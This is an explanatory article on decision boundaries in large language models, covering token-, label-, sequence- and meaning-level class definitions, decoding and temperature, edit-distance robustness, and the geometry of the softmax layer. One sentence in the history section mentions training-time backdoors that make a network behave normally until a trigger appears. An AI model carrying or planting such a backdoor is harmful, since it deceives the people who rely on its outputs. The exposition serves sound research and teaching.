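# Decision boundaries of large language models: how to define them, approximate them and use them to interpret behaviour

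## What is a decision boundary, and how does a language model choose its words?

In machine learning, a decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's answer changes from one class to another. The idea comes from classifiers, programs that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, or cat, dog or ship. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also has decision boundaries, because it writes by repeatedly choosing from a fixed vocabulary. At every step it scores all the words and word pieces in that vocabulary and outputs one of them. If a chatbot answers one request but refuses a similar one, there is a boundary between them where a change of wording switches the output from an answer to a refusal.

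### Two features, two labels

Suppose a program sorts leaves into two species, A and B, from their length and width in centimetres. It computes a score, 3 × length + 4 × width − 12, and answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. If we plot length on one axis and width on the other, every possible leaf is a point, and the points with a score of exactly zero form a straight line called the decision boundary. The areas on either side of the line are called decision regions, and the program gives every leaf in a region the same label.

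A leaf 4 cm long and 3 cm wide has a score of 12, so the program answers A. The leaf's "margin" can mean either the score itself or the distance on the graph paper from the leaf to the nearest point of the line, which is 2.4 cm. Multiplying all three numbers in the formula by ten raises this leaf's score to 120 but doesn't change any leaf's label or distance from the line. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) draws the same distinction for large networks. For a language model, the score is easy to compute but the distance is hard even to define, so a claim that some prompt lies "close to the boundary" needs checking.

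A neural network, a stack of simple numerical operations whose weights come from training, can produce a curved boundary. It can also split a region up. Princeton University's course page *Decision Boundaries* points out that one region may consist of two or more pieces that do not touch. A straight path may then leave region A, cross region B and enter A again.

### Many labels

With more than two classes, a classifier usually assigns each class a probability and answers with the most probable one. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical definition of a decision boundary, then extends it to language models. In the classical definition, the boundary is the set of inputs for which at least two classes have equal probability and no other class has a higher one. The last condition excludes ties that don't affect the answer. If three classes have probabilities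 of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, two of them tie, but a small change to the input doesn't change the answer. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition. The shorter formula in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) requires only that two classes have the same score, so, read literally, it also includes ties between classes that score below the top one.

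The boundary can also be defined without scores. A point lies on it if every neighbourhood around that point, however small, contains inputs with different answers. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) use this definition in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar one, which defines a boundary for each pair of classes and then joins these into one. Both definitions assume that inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts, which is true of a pixel's brightness but not of a sentence.

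Even for images, researchers cannot map the whole boundary by testing a grid of inputs. As Burfitt and colleagues point out, a grid with 100 steps along each axis needs 10,000 points for two features and 100ⁿ points for n features, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. Computing the exact distance from an image to a deep network's boundary is also intractable, according to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020). Researchers instead search for a small change that flips the label. The size of that change is an upper limit on the distance, because the search may have missed a smaller one.

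### Why researchers studied boundaries before language models

The hopes for boundary analysis come from earlier work on classifiers. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 was a classifier with a flat boundary, and for decades the main question was how well such a surface could separate two groups of data. When deep networks took over image recognition in the 2010s, robustness became the pressing concern. Researchers found that a small, carefully chosen change to an image could flip its label, which meant that the boundary ran very close to ordinary images. They called the altered images adversarial examples and soon began training networks on them as a defence. Others studied capacity, or how complicated a function a network can learn. A heavily folded boundary may be a sign that the network has fitted accidents of its training data. In a third line of work, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed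 in 2017 that someone who tampers with training can plant a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally until a particular mark appears in the input. Liang and colleagues describe such a backdoor as a hidden shift of the boundary.

Later work on image classifiers has sharpened the first two points. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on through dozens of directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. So the boundary lies near an ordinary image in many directions, and adversarial examples are not rare or isolated. Training on adversarial examples moved the boundary further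 away and flattened it. The training method affected the boundary's shape more than the network's design or accuracy did.

The evidence on capacity is more mixed. Burfitt and colleagues estimated the size of the boundary surface and found that smaller boundaries went with better accuracy in convolutional networks, which are suited to images. In fully connected networks, which are not specialised for images, the relation between boundary size and accuracy varied from task to task.

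### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

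pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. The full set of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

Suppose a prompt asks whether a museum is open on Monday, and the only possible next tokens are "Yes", with a logit of 2.0, and "No", with a logit of 1.2. Then e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.2 is about 3.32, which add up to 10.71. Dividing each by this sum gives "Yes" a probability of about 0.69 and "No" about 0.31.

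The difference between the two logits, 0.8, is also the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities. When taken between the two most probable outputs, this difference is called the confidence gap. Natural logarithms are measured in nats, so the gap here is 0.8 nats. A third token with a lower logit would take probability away from both "Yes" and "No", but the gap between them would stay at 0.8 nats. Adding 5 to every logit would not change the probabilities, so a logit is informative only when compared with another. For this reason, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes logits as fixed only up to a shift.

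If we reword the question slightly so that both logits are 1.6, each token has a probability of 0.5, the confidence gap is zero, and the prompt lies on a decision boundary. The many-class definition therefore applies unchanged to a single step of a language model, with the tokens as the classes.

### From probabilities to a text

At each step, the model outputs a probability for every token, and a separate rule picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one for each token, with each piece as long as its token's probability. In the museum example, "Yes" takes up 69 per cent of the line, so in 100 runs of the same prompt, greedy decoding would produce "Yes" every time and sampling would produce it about 69 times.

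The decoding method affects what an observer sees at a boundary. Suppose a series of small rewordings moves the lead of "Yes" over "No" from 0.8 nats to zero and then to −0.8. Under greedy decoding, the answer is "Yes" until the tie and "No" after it. Under sampling, the share of "Yes" falls gradually from 69 per cent to 50 and then to 31.

Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before softmax, and it controls how steeply the probability changes with the gap between them. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap of 0.8 doubles to 1.6 and the probability of "Yes" rises to about 0.83. At a temperature of 2, the gap halves to 0.4 and the probability falls to about 0.60. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens or break ties, so it doesn't move the boundary for the next token. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that software which offers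 this setting usually switches to greedy decoding or something close to it. On the boundary, where the top tokens tie exactly, they say greedy decoding typically follows a software convention of choosing the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary.

Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often between 0.9 and 0.95. They do this because small risks add up over a long text. Aboulalaâ calculates that with a 3 per cent chance of an implausible token at each step, at least one is almost certain to appear within 500 steps. Everything after it then builds on the mistake.

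Greedy decoding is guaranteed to give the same text only if the weights, the prompt and the arithmetic are all the same, and the arithmetic on a shared server sometimes varies. Hydari and Iqbal list the other requests in the batch and low-level numerical routines among the things that can shift the probabilities slightly before sampling. A tiny shift can change the answer close enough to a boundary but has no effect far from one.

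### The probability of a whole answer

Once the decoding rule has picked a token, the system appends it to the text and the model computes a new distribution, and so on until the answer ends. The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of a token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. In practice, programs add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because the product shrinks very fast. If the leading token had a probability of 0.69 at each of 20 steps, the answer made up of those tokens would have a probability of about 0.0006.

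Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer. In the museum example, suppose that after "Yes" the model spreads its probability over many continuations (opening hours, exceptions, a link), and that the most probable one, a full stop that ends the answer, has a probability of 0.40. After "No", a full stop has 0.95. The answer "Yes." then has a probability of 0.69 × 0.40, or about 0.28, and "No." has 0.31 × 0.95, or about 0.29. Greedy decoding writes "Yes.", and 69 per cent of sampled answers begin with "Yes", but the most probable complete answer is "No." A prompt can therefore be well inside the "Yes" region when regions are defined by the first token, but in the "No" region when they are defined by the most probable complete answer.

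### No short list of classes

An image classifier with ten labels has at most 45 pairs of classes to compare. If each complete text counts as a class, there are far too many pairs to compare, even for short texts. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of 20 tokens. Liang and colleagues do the same calculation for a version of Qwen-3, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a maximum sequence length of 32,768 tokens. They report roughly 10 to the power of 169,790, though the exact multiplication gives an exponent nearer 169,793.

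This is better read as an upper bound on the number of decision regions, though they present it as the number itself. A text has its own region only if some prompt makes it the most probable answer, and presumably no prompt does that for most strings of random tokens. Even so, finding a tie directly from the definition would require comparing the probabilities of all those texts for every prompt of interest.

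Complete texts may not be the right classes either. If each text is its own class, there is a boundary between "I can't help with that." and "Sorry, I can't help with that.", but anyone who wants to know where a model starts to refuse would put both in the same class.

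## What can a boundary mean when inputs and outputs are both text?

A boundary separates classes, so finding one in a language model requires choosing the classes first. Researchers have used single next tokens, a few label tokens, complete answers, and groups of answers with the same meaning as classes. The same prompt can lie on a boundary under one choice and far from any boundary under another.

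### Four choices of class

The narrowest choice makes every token in the vocabulary a class. If z(a | x) is the logit of token a after the text x, the next-token boundary consists of all texts for which two tokens a and b satisfy

z(a | x) = z(b | x) ≥ z(c | x) for every other token c.

The text x includes any part of the answer the model has already written, so an answer of 50 tokens involves 50 such decisions, each with its own confidence gap.

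Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare only a few logits. They assign each class i a token c(i), such as "Foo" for one class and "Bar" for the other, and take the class whose token has the largest logit:

class(x) = the i for which z(c(i) | x) is largest.

Label-restricted prediction compares only the logits of the label tokens, so with two labels the boundary is wherever z(c(1) | x) = z(c(2) | x). This makes the language model an ordinary classifier, but its most probable next token may not be a label. Suppose a chatbot's next token is "Sure" with probability 0.90, "A" with 0.06 and "B" with 0.04. Label-restricted prediction gives A. If the probabilities of A and B were swapped, the prediction would change to B, but the chatbot would still most likely begin with "Sure".

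Liang and colleagues make every complete answer a class. Their sequence-level boundary consists of the prompts for which two different answers y and y′ satisfy

P(y | x) = P(y′ | x) ≥ P(u | x) for every other answer u.

The two answers tie when the products of their token probabilities are equal, even if the probabilities differ at individual tokens. One answer may fall behind at its third token and catch up at its tenth. For Qwen-3, this definition produces the roughly 10 to the power of 169,790 classes mentioned earlier, and around 10 to the power of 339,580 pairs that could tie. But apart from ties, each prompt has one most probable answer, so there cannot be more regions than prompts. Qwen-3's vocabulary allows only about 4 × 10¹⁰³ prompts of 20 tokens.

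The last choice is the meaning class, a group G of answers that a researcher counts as the same. Its probability is the sum over its members:

P(G | x) = Σ P(y | x), taken over all answers y in G.

The boundary is where two groups of wordings have the same summed probability and no third group has a higher sum. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) use this sum in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* and point out that computing it requires a list of every wording in the group, which rarely exists. Researchers can instead sample answers and sort them into groups, which adds some noise. They also have to decide which answers belong in each group. "Yes, but only for members" could count as a yes or as a class of its own, and the boundary moves with that decision.

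### When the top answer and the top meaning differ

Suppose a model's complete answers to a yes-or-no question are "No." with probability 0.32, "Yes." with 0.30, "Yes, it is." with 0.25 and other texts with the remaining 0.13. If each text is a class, the prompt is in the "No." region, because "No." is the most probable complete answer. If each meaning is a class, the prompt is in the yes region, because the two yes answers total 0.55 and answers meaning no total at most 0.45. The prompt is also in the "Yes" region under the next-token definition, because answers that begin with "Yes" have a total probability of at least 0.55.

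The confidence gaps also differ. The gap between the top two complete answers is ln(0.32/0.30), or about 0.06 nats, so the prompt is almost on the sequence-level boundary. A rewording that moved 0.02 of the probability from "No." to "Yes." would cross it. The gap between the two meanings is at least ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 nats, and the same rewording would widen it.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the underlying problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of one idea compete for a fixed amount of probability, so an idea with many common wordings can lose to an idea with only one. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, and it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with the rarer wording "U.S. of A.", the model gave "Canada" the higher probability.

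Wiegreffe and colleagues provide a test for when this competition cannot change the result. It cannot if the total probability left outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. In their example, the question is what a person should use to submerge themselves in water. "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10, less than the gap of 0.20. Even if all of the remaining 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that meaning would reach only 0.45.

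In the yes-or-no example, with "No." and "Yes." as the listed answers, the remainder is 0.38 and the lead is 0.02, so the test can't guarantee that the most probable wording expresses the most probable meaning. In this example it doesn't, but failing the test doesn't prove that. A good prompt can make failures rare. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the answer choices in the prompt and added two worked examples, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5 per cent of the predictions of instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions).

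Liang and colleagues treat each wording as a separate class. They argue that answers with the same meaning will occupy adjacent or overlapping regions, so the map will still reflect their similarity. Using separate classes keeps the definition exact, but the gap is zero whether two polite refusals tie or a refusal ties with a full answer. A researcher therefore has to read the two tied texts to find out whether the model's behaviour changes at the boundary.

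### Label choices and written answers

Many evaluations use label-restricted prediction because it needs only one step of the model and nobody has to read the answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether these predictions match what chat models write. They gave six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 multiple-choice survey questions about public issues, and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written answer. The two differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, and in 13.3 per cent for the largest, with 70 billion. Some mismatches came from refusals and others from answers that opened with a phrase such as "Sure". Telling the models to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it.

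An irrelevant example can shift the two boundaries by different amounts, enlarging the region where a label has the highest probability more than the region where the written answer gives that label. In one experiment, when the prompt contained a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model gave the letter C the highest probability about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent when the prompt had an instruction to begin with a letter and no sample question. The model's written answers after the sample question were spread more evenly over the options.

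To compare written answers, a person or a program must first sort them into meaning classes. Wang and colleagues found that searching the text for the option matched their human labels only 55 per cent of the time, while a language model they trained on 1,000 labelled answers matched them 99 per cent of the time. The effort seems worthwhile, since *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first-token choices when the prompt changed. The exception was a Mistral model whose first tokens and written answers agreed, where both were about equally robust.

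Newer models can have far more concentrated first-token distributions than these older ones, but that doesn't make the first token a better guide to the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested Gemma4-31B-it, an instruction-tuned model, on school mathematics problems. The most probable first token had an average probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, a difference of about 15 nats. When the experimenters forced the model to begin with each of the less probable tokens and let it finish, the share of correct solutions barely changed. In the version without instruction tuning, whose first-token probabilities were less concentrated, correctness fell from 70 per cent with the most probable first token to 55 per cent with the twentieth. A prompt may therefore be very far from a next-token boundary even though the tokens on the other side lead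 to equally good answers.

### The most probable answer and the usual answer

The sequence-level boundary depends on the single most probable answer, called the mode. Greedy decoding can miss it, as in the museum example, because the most probable next token may lead to many improbable continuations. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, describes beam search as a common mitigation. Beam search keeps several promising partial answers at each step instead of one, but it can still discard the beginning of the most probable answer.

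Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found the exact mode, or most probable answer, for models with 7 billion weights. Adding a token never raises the probability of a text, so their search can drop a partial answer and all its continuations once it is less probable than the best complete answer so far. They ran the search on 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the mode was empty for 70.7 per cent of them. For two fine-tuned versions, Alpaca and Guanaco, it was empty for 16 and 7.7 per cent. Some of the other modes were also useless, such as a copy of the prompt.

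Even a perfectly trained model can give an empty answer the highest probability. Yoshida and colleagues explain this with an imaginary training set. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a fraction ε of the training examples contains one of ten bad texts instead. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text ε/10. The bad texts become the most probable answers once ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, each bad text is far more probable than any single good abstract, yet sampling from the model produces a bad text only about once in a trillion tries. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the ten bad texts would have to make up more than a third of the data to become the most probable answers.

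The mode is most misleading for open-ended prompts, where the probability is spread over many good answers. When LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) compared beam search with sampling in machine translation, using 1,000 samples per sentence. For English to German, on text from a different domain than the training data, the samples included the beam-search translation for fewer than half of the sentences. For language pairs with little training data, they included it for fewer than one sentence in ten. The samples included an empty translation for between 2.8 and 33.3 per cent of the out-of-domain sentences, and in those cases it appeared on average only 1.2 times in 1,000. Yet earlier work by Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) suggests that the empty translation is often the single most probable output of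 such models.

A sequence-level map of LLaMA-7B would therefore put most of the 1,000 test prompts in a single region for the empty answer, although users would rarely see that answer. The rates may be much lower for current chatbots, since fine-tuning reduced them sharply even in 2023. A researcher can also exclude bad answers before looking for the most probable one. Yoshida and colleagues fixed the answer's length in advance for a translation model and a story model, and the most probable texts were nearly always fluent if the length left room for a full sentence. The boundary is then where answers of that length tie for most probable, which differs from the boundary Liang and colleagues define.

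### Neighbouring prompts

The definitions so far require exact ties, but a prompt can only change by whole characters or tokens. The model produces one set of probabilities for each prompt, and the top two will usually differ. If they are equal, numerical rounding may be the cause. Under these definitions, a collection of thousands of prompts might contain no boundary points, even if half get one answer and half get another.

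A more useful definition takes a pair of neighbouring prompts, x and x′, and says that the boundary runs between them if

d(x, x′) = 1 and class(x) ≠ class(x′).

Here d is a distance between texts. A common choice is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For example, "Monday" and "Sunday" are two edits apart. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this distance is a metric. Its properties include being the same in both directions and never being shortened by going through a third text. One could also count changes to whole tokens or words, and each choice gives a prompt different neighbours.

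Pairs of prompts that differ by one edit but get different answers are easy to find once any two prompts with different answers are known. A researcher can write a chain of single edits that leads from one known prompt to the other. The answer must change at some step. To locate a change, the researcher tests the prompt in the middle of the chain, keeps a half whose ends have different answers, and repeats. For a chain of 16 edits, this takes four tests once the two ends have been tested. The chain may cross the boundary several times, though, and the search finds only one crossing. Many of the prompts along the way may also contain half-changed words that no user would type.

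Testing all the neighbours of a prompt takes more computation. A 100-character prompt written with the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard has about 19,000 possible single edits and well over 100 million pairs of edits.

Another approach is to vary something continuous and look for the point where the answer changes. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, did this with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens. They mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions:

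e(α) = (1 − α) × e(apples) + α × e(bananas), with α going from 0 to 1.

They replaced "apples" in the question "Are apples red?" with the mixture. As α increased, the output of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, moved smoothly from "yes" to "no". At some value of α the two answers are equally likely, so this line has a true crossing point.

The crossing depends on the question. When the question was whether the mixture was a fruit, the answer was "yes" all the way along the same line. When the question was about its most common colour, Llama 3 and several other models answered "red" at one end, "green" in the middle and "yellow" at the other end, so a third region lies between the other two. None of the mixtures matches the embedding of a real token, so these crossings describe the model's function at inputs that no typed prompt can produce.

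Marro and colleagues also varied how much a token counts in the weighted sums that a language model uses to combine information from its input tokens. They multiplied the token's contribution by a number they call its duration, which is normally 1. They gave Llama 3 a sentence containing the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned. As they reduced the durations of the four words without changing the text, the most probable answer crossed three boundaries, from 4 to 3, then to 2, then to 1, with a gradual transition each time.

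Numbers written in the prompt offer a continuous quantity that users can type. Zhao and colleagues describe each item to be classified by two numbers and ask the model to label every point on a 50-by-50 grid of values, which takes 2,500 queries. A boundary lies between any two adjacent grid points with different labels, but its position is known only to within one grid step. The approach also treats close numbers as close inputs, although a language model processes them as strings of tokens. "99.9" and "100.0" differ by only 0.1 but are four character edits apart, while "1.0" and "9.0" differ by 8 but are one edit apart.

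### Confidence gaps and edit counts

Calling a prompt "close to the boundary" can mean either that the confidence gap between answers is small or that a few edits to the prompt would change the answer.

Suppose a prompt states "The museum is now open on Mondays" and asks whether a visitor can go in on Monday. A model might favour "Yes" by 6 nats, which makes it about 400 times as probable as "No". Changing "now" to "not" replaces only one letter, but it may be enough to change the answer despite the wide gap. Suppose another prompt asks whether a coin will land heads, and the model favours "Yes" by only 0.1 nats. Misspelling "coin" or adding a comma might shift both logits by nearly the same amount, so that "Yes" stays ahead. Changing the answer to the second prompt could therefore take many more edits than changing the answer to the first, even though its gap is smaller.

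The two measures are connected only if something limits how much an edit can change the gap. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, use such a limit. Let g(x) be the gap between the top class and a rival, and let G be the most that any single edit, in any text, can change it. Then the number of edits that the answer is certain to survive against that rival is at least

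g(x) / G, rounded down.

With several rivals, the smallest of these numbers applies. If the gap is 9 nats and no edit can change it by more than 4, the answer will stay the same after any two edits. It may stay the same after many more, because G is the largest change that any edit can make to any prompt's gap, and most edits have less effect. In the museum example, a single letter changes the gap by more than 6 nats, so G is larger than 6. The formula then gives no guarantee for prompts with a gap of 6 nats or less, including those whose answers would stay the same after dozens of edits.

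Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculated G for small convolutional text classifiers by multiplying together limits on each layer's effect, and trained the classifiers to keep G at 1 or below. In a collection of news articles sorted by topic, they could guarantee a correct label for 38.80 per cent of the texts after any single-character edit, and for 13.93 per cent after any two edits. These classifiers are far simpler than a language model, and their training kept the gap from changing quickly. For a language model without a limit on how quickly the gap can change, a large confidence gap doesn't guarantee that the answer will stay the same after even one edit.

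As with images, any set of edits that changes the answer gives an upper limit on the distance. The true distance lies between that limit and any guaranteed minimum, and the confidence gap alone doesn't show where.

### Knowledge boundaries

Some research on language models uses "boundary" figuratively. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for example, surveys work on a model's "knowledge boundary", the limit of what it knows. Liang and colleagues count this survey among the works that use the decision boundary as a metaphor without constructing one.

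A model's knowledge boundary and its decision boundaries can be in quite different places. If a model gives a false date with a log-probability 8 nats higher than any other answer's, the question is outside the knowledge boundary but far from a decision boundary. Another question may be inside the knowledge boundary but on a sequence-level decision boundary, because the correct answers "Paris" and "It is Paris" are exactly tied in probability.

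A researcher could turn part of the knowledge boundary metaphor into a decision boundary by sorting responses by meaning into two classes, those that attempt an answer and those that admit ignorance. The prompts for which the two classes are equally likely would show where the model stops attempting answers. Finding out whether its knowledge also ends there requires checking the answers against the facts.

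## What does the boundary between next words look like inside the model?

The next-token boundary has an exact and simple form just before the model computes the logits. A language model converts the tokens of a prompt into vectors, or lists of numbers, and transforms them layer by layer. The last layer produces a vector h, from which the model computes a logit for every possible next token. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an openly available model with about 4 billion weights, computes 248,320 logits from a vector of 2,560 numbers. Every possible h in this model is a point in a 2,560-dimensional space, and flat surfaces divide this space into the decision regions of the tokens.

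### A flat boundary and the distance to it

Each token t has its own vector wₜ, which is as long as h, and in some models also a bias bₜ, a single number. To get the logit, the model multiplies wₜ and h number by number, adds up the products and adds the bias:

zₜ = wₜ · h + bₜ

Tokens m and n tie when zₘ = zₙ. Moving everything to one side gives the boundary equation that Liang and colleagues state for any classifier with a last layer of this kind:

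(wₘ − wₙ) · h + (bₘ − bₙ) = 0

Training fixes the token vectors and biases, so the equation is linear in h, the only unknown. Its solutions form a straight line if h has two dimensions, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent, if it has more. Only the part where no third token has a higher logit than these two belongs to the decision boundary.

The left-hand side of the equation is the gap zₘ − zₙ. The quickest way to shrink a positive gap is to move h in the direction opposite to wₘ − wₙ. Each unit of movement then reduces the gap by ‖wₘ − wₙ‖, the length of that vector, so the distance from h to the surface is

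|zₘ − zₙ| / ‖wₘ − wₙ‖

Suppose wₘ = (2, 1), wₙ = (1, 2) and h = (3, 1), with no biases. The logits are 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 for m and 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 for n. The difference between the token vectors, (1, −1), has length √2, so the distance from h to the boundary is 2/√2, or about 1.41. The nearest point on the boundary is (2, 2), where both logits are 6.

The runner-up is not always the token with the nearest boundary. If a third token p has the vector (0, 4), its logit at h is 4, which puts it in third place. But its vector differs from wₘ by (2, −3), which has a length of about 3.61, so the distance from h to a tie between m and p is 3/3.61, or about 0.83. Finding the distance from h to the edge of its region therefore means calculating the distance to a tie with every rival and taking the smallest.

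### Convex regions

The region of token m is the set of hidden states h for which m's logit is at least as high as every other token's. Each comparison with another token restricts h to one side of a hyperplane, so the region is the overlap of many half-spaces, as Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) explain in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*.

Such a region is always convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If m leads n by 2 at one point and by 6 at another, its lead is 4 halfway between them and stays between 2 and 6 along the whole line. m's lead over every other token also stays positive, for the same reason. A straight path in this space therefore can't leave a token's region and enter it again.

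Without biases, doubling h doubles every logit and leaves their order unchanged. Each region is then a wedge or cone that extends outwards from the origin without end. Biases shift the surfaces away from the origin and can enclose a region.

### Are the regions Voronoi cells?

A Voronoi diagram divides a space among a list of fixed points, called sites, by giving each location to the nearest site. Liang and colleagues describe the regions of a linear last layer as a Voronoi partition without attaching any conditions. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, provides an identity that shows which conditions are needed if the token vectors are to be the sites:

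wₜ · h = −½‖h − wₜ‖² + ½‖h‖² + ½‖wₜ‖²

The term ½‖h‖² is the same for every token and doesn't affect their order. Adding the bias and multiplying by −2 shows that the top token is the one with the smallest value of

‖h − wₜ‖² − (‖wₜ‖² + 2bₜ)

This is the rule for a power diagram, a Voronoi diagram in which each site has a weight that enlarges or shrinks its cell. Here the weight is ‖wₜ‖² + 2bₜ. If all the weights are equal, the diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram of the token vectors. This happens if the biases exactly cancel the differences in squared length, or if there are no biases and all the token vectors have the same length. Mabrok states the equal-length condition when deriving the nearest-vector rule but omits it from the formal definition of the regions.

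The condition fails, for example, when the two tokens' vectors are (1, 0) and (3, 0). If h = (1, 0), it equals the first token's vector, but that token's logit is 1 and the other's is 3. The boundary runs through the origin instead of halfway between the two vectors.

Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, reports that the lengths are nearly equal in Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with a standard deviation less than 5 per cent of the average. Whether that is close enough for the nearest vector to belong to the top token depends on how long the vectors are, because the identity contains their squared lengths. The difference in ½‖w‖² is only about 0.05 nats between vectors of length 1 and 1.05, but about 5 nats between lengths 10 and 10.5, which is enough in many cases for the nearest vector to belong to a different token.

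### Tokens that can never come first

A token may have no region at all. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved that, in a model without biases, this is true of any token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all the points.

In a two-dimensional example, the token vectors A = (0, 2), B = (−2, −1) and C = (2, −1) form a triangle, and a fourth, D = (0, 0.5), lies inside it. D equals half of A plus a quarter each of B and C, so its logit is always the same weighted average of their logits and can't exceed the largest of them. Even at h = (0, 4), which points in the same direction as D, D's logit is 2 and A's is 8. All four logits are equal at the origin, and everywhere else D's is lower than at least one of the others.

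Greedy decoding can therefore choose D only at that one tie. Sampling can still draw D, since softmax gives every token some probability, but D can't be more likely than the leading token.

A bias can give such a token a region where it comes first. If D has a bias of 1 and the others have none, that region is a small triangle around the origin. Demeter and colleagues' theorem leaves out biases, but they found that the biases in one of their models were small and that the affected words still had low probabilities. Grivas and colleagues include biases, and point out that an enclosed region may still be useless if the earlier layers never produce a vector inside it.

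Demeter and colleagues searched for affected words in small language models of a type older than the transformer. Their approximate method flagged 6,155 words in a model with 50-dimensional vectors and 2,064 in a 200-dimensional model of the same design. For the 50-dimensional model, they also found the highest probability that the model gave each word anywhere in the training text. The 500 highest of these values averaged 0.004 per cent among flagged words and 44.3 per cent among the rest.

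Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test of whether any h puts a given token first. They start with h equal to the token's own vector and check which token comes first. If another token does, they reflect h across the boundary between the two tokens and check again. If the given token still isn't first after 2,500 reflections, they use linear programming, a method for solving systems of inequalities, to find a suitable h or prove that none exists.

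They found no such tokens in seven widely used language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Among 143 translation models, 13 had them, all from one collection of 32 models with 512-dimensional vectors and biases. Most of the tokens were single characters or encoding artifacts, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports none in two other language models checked with the same code.

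All of these models are small or old by current standards, but newer ones have more dimensions, which makes the problem less likely. With random weights and 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expect every token to be able to come first once the vectors have more than about 30 dimensions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that having far fewer dimensions than tokens need not restrict which token comes first. Two dimensions are enough for a vocabulary of any size if all the token vectors lie on a circle, because each token then comes first in its own direction. That arrangement is deliberately chosen, though, and a trained model's weights may still prevent a few tokens from ever coming first.

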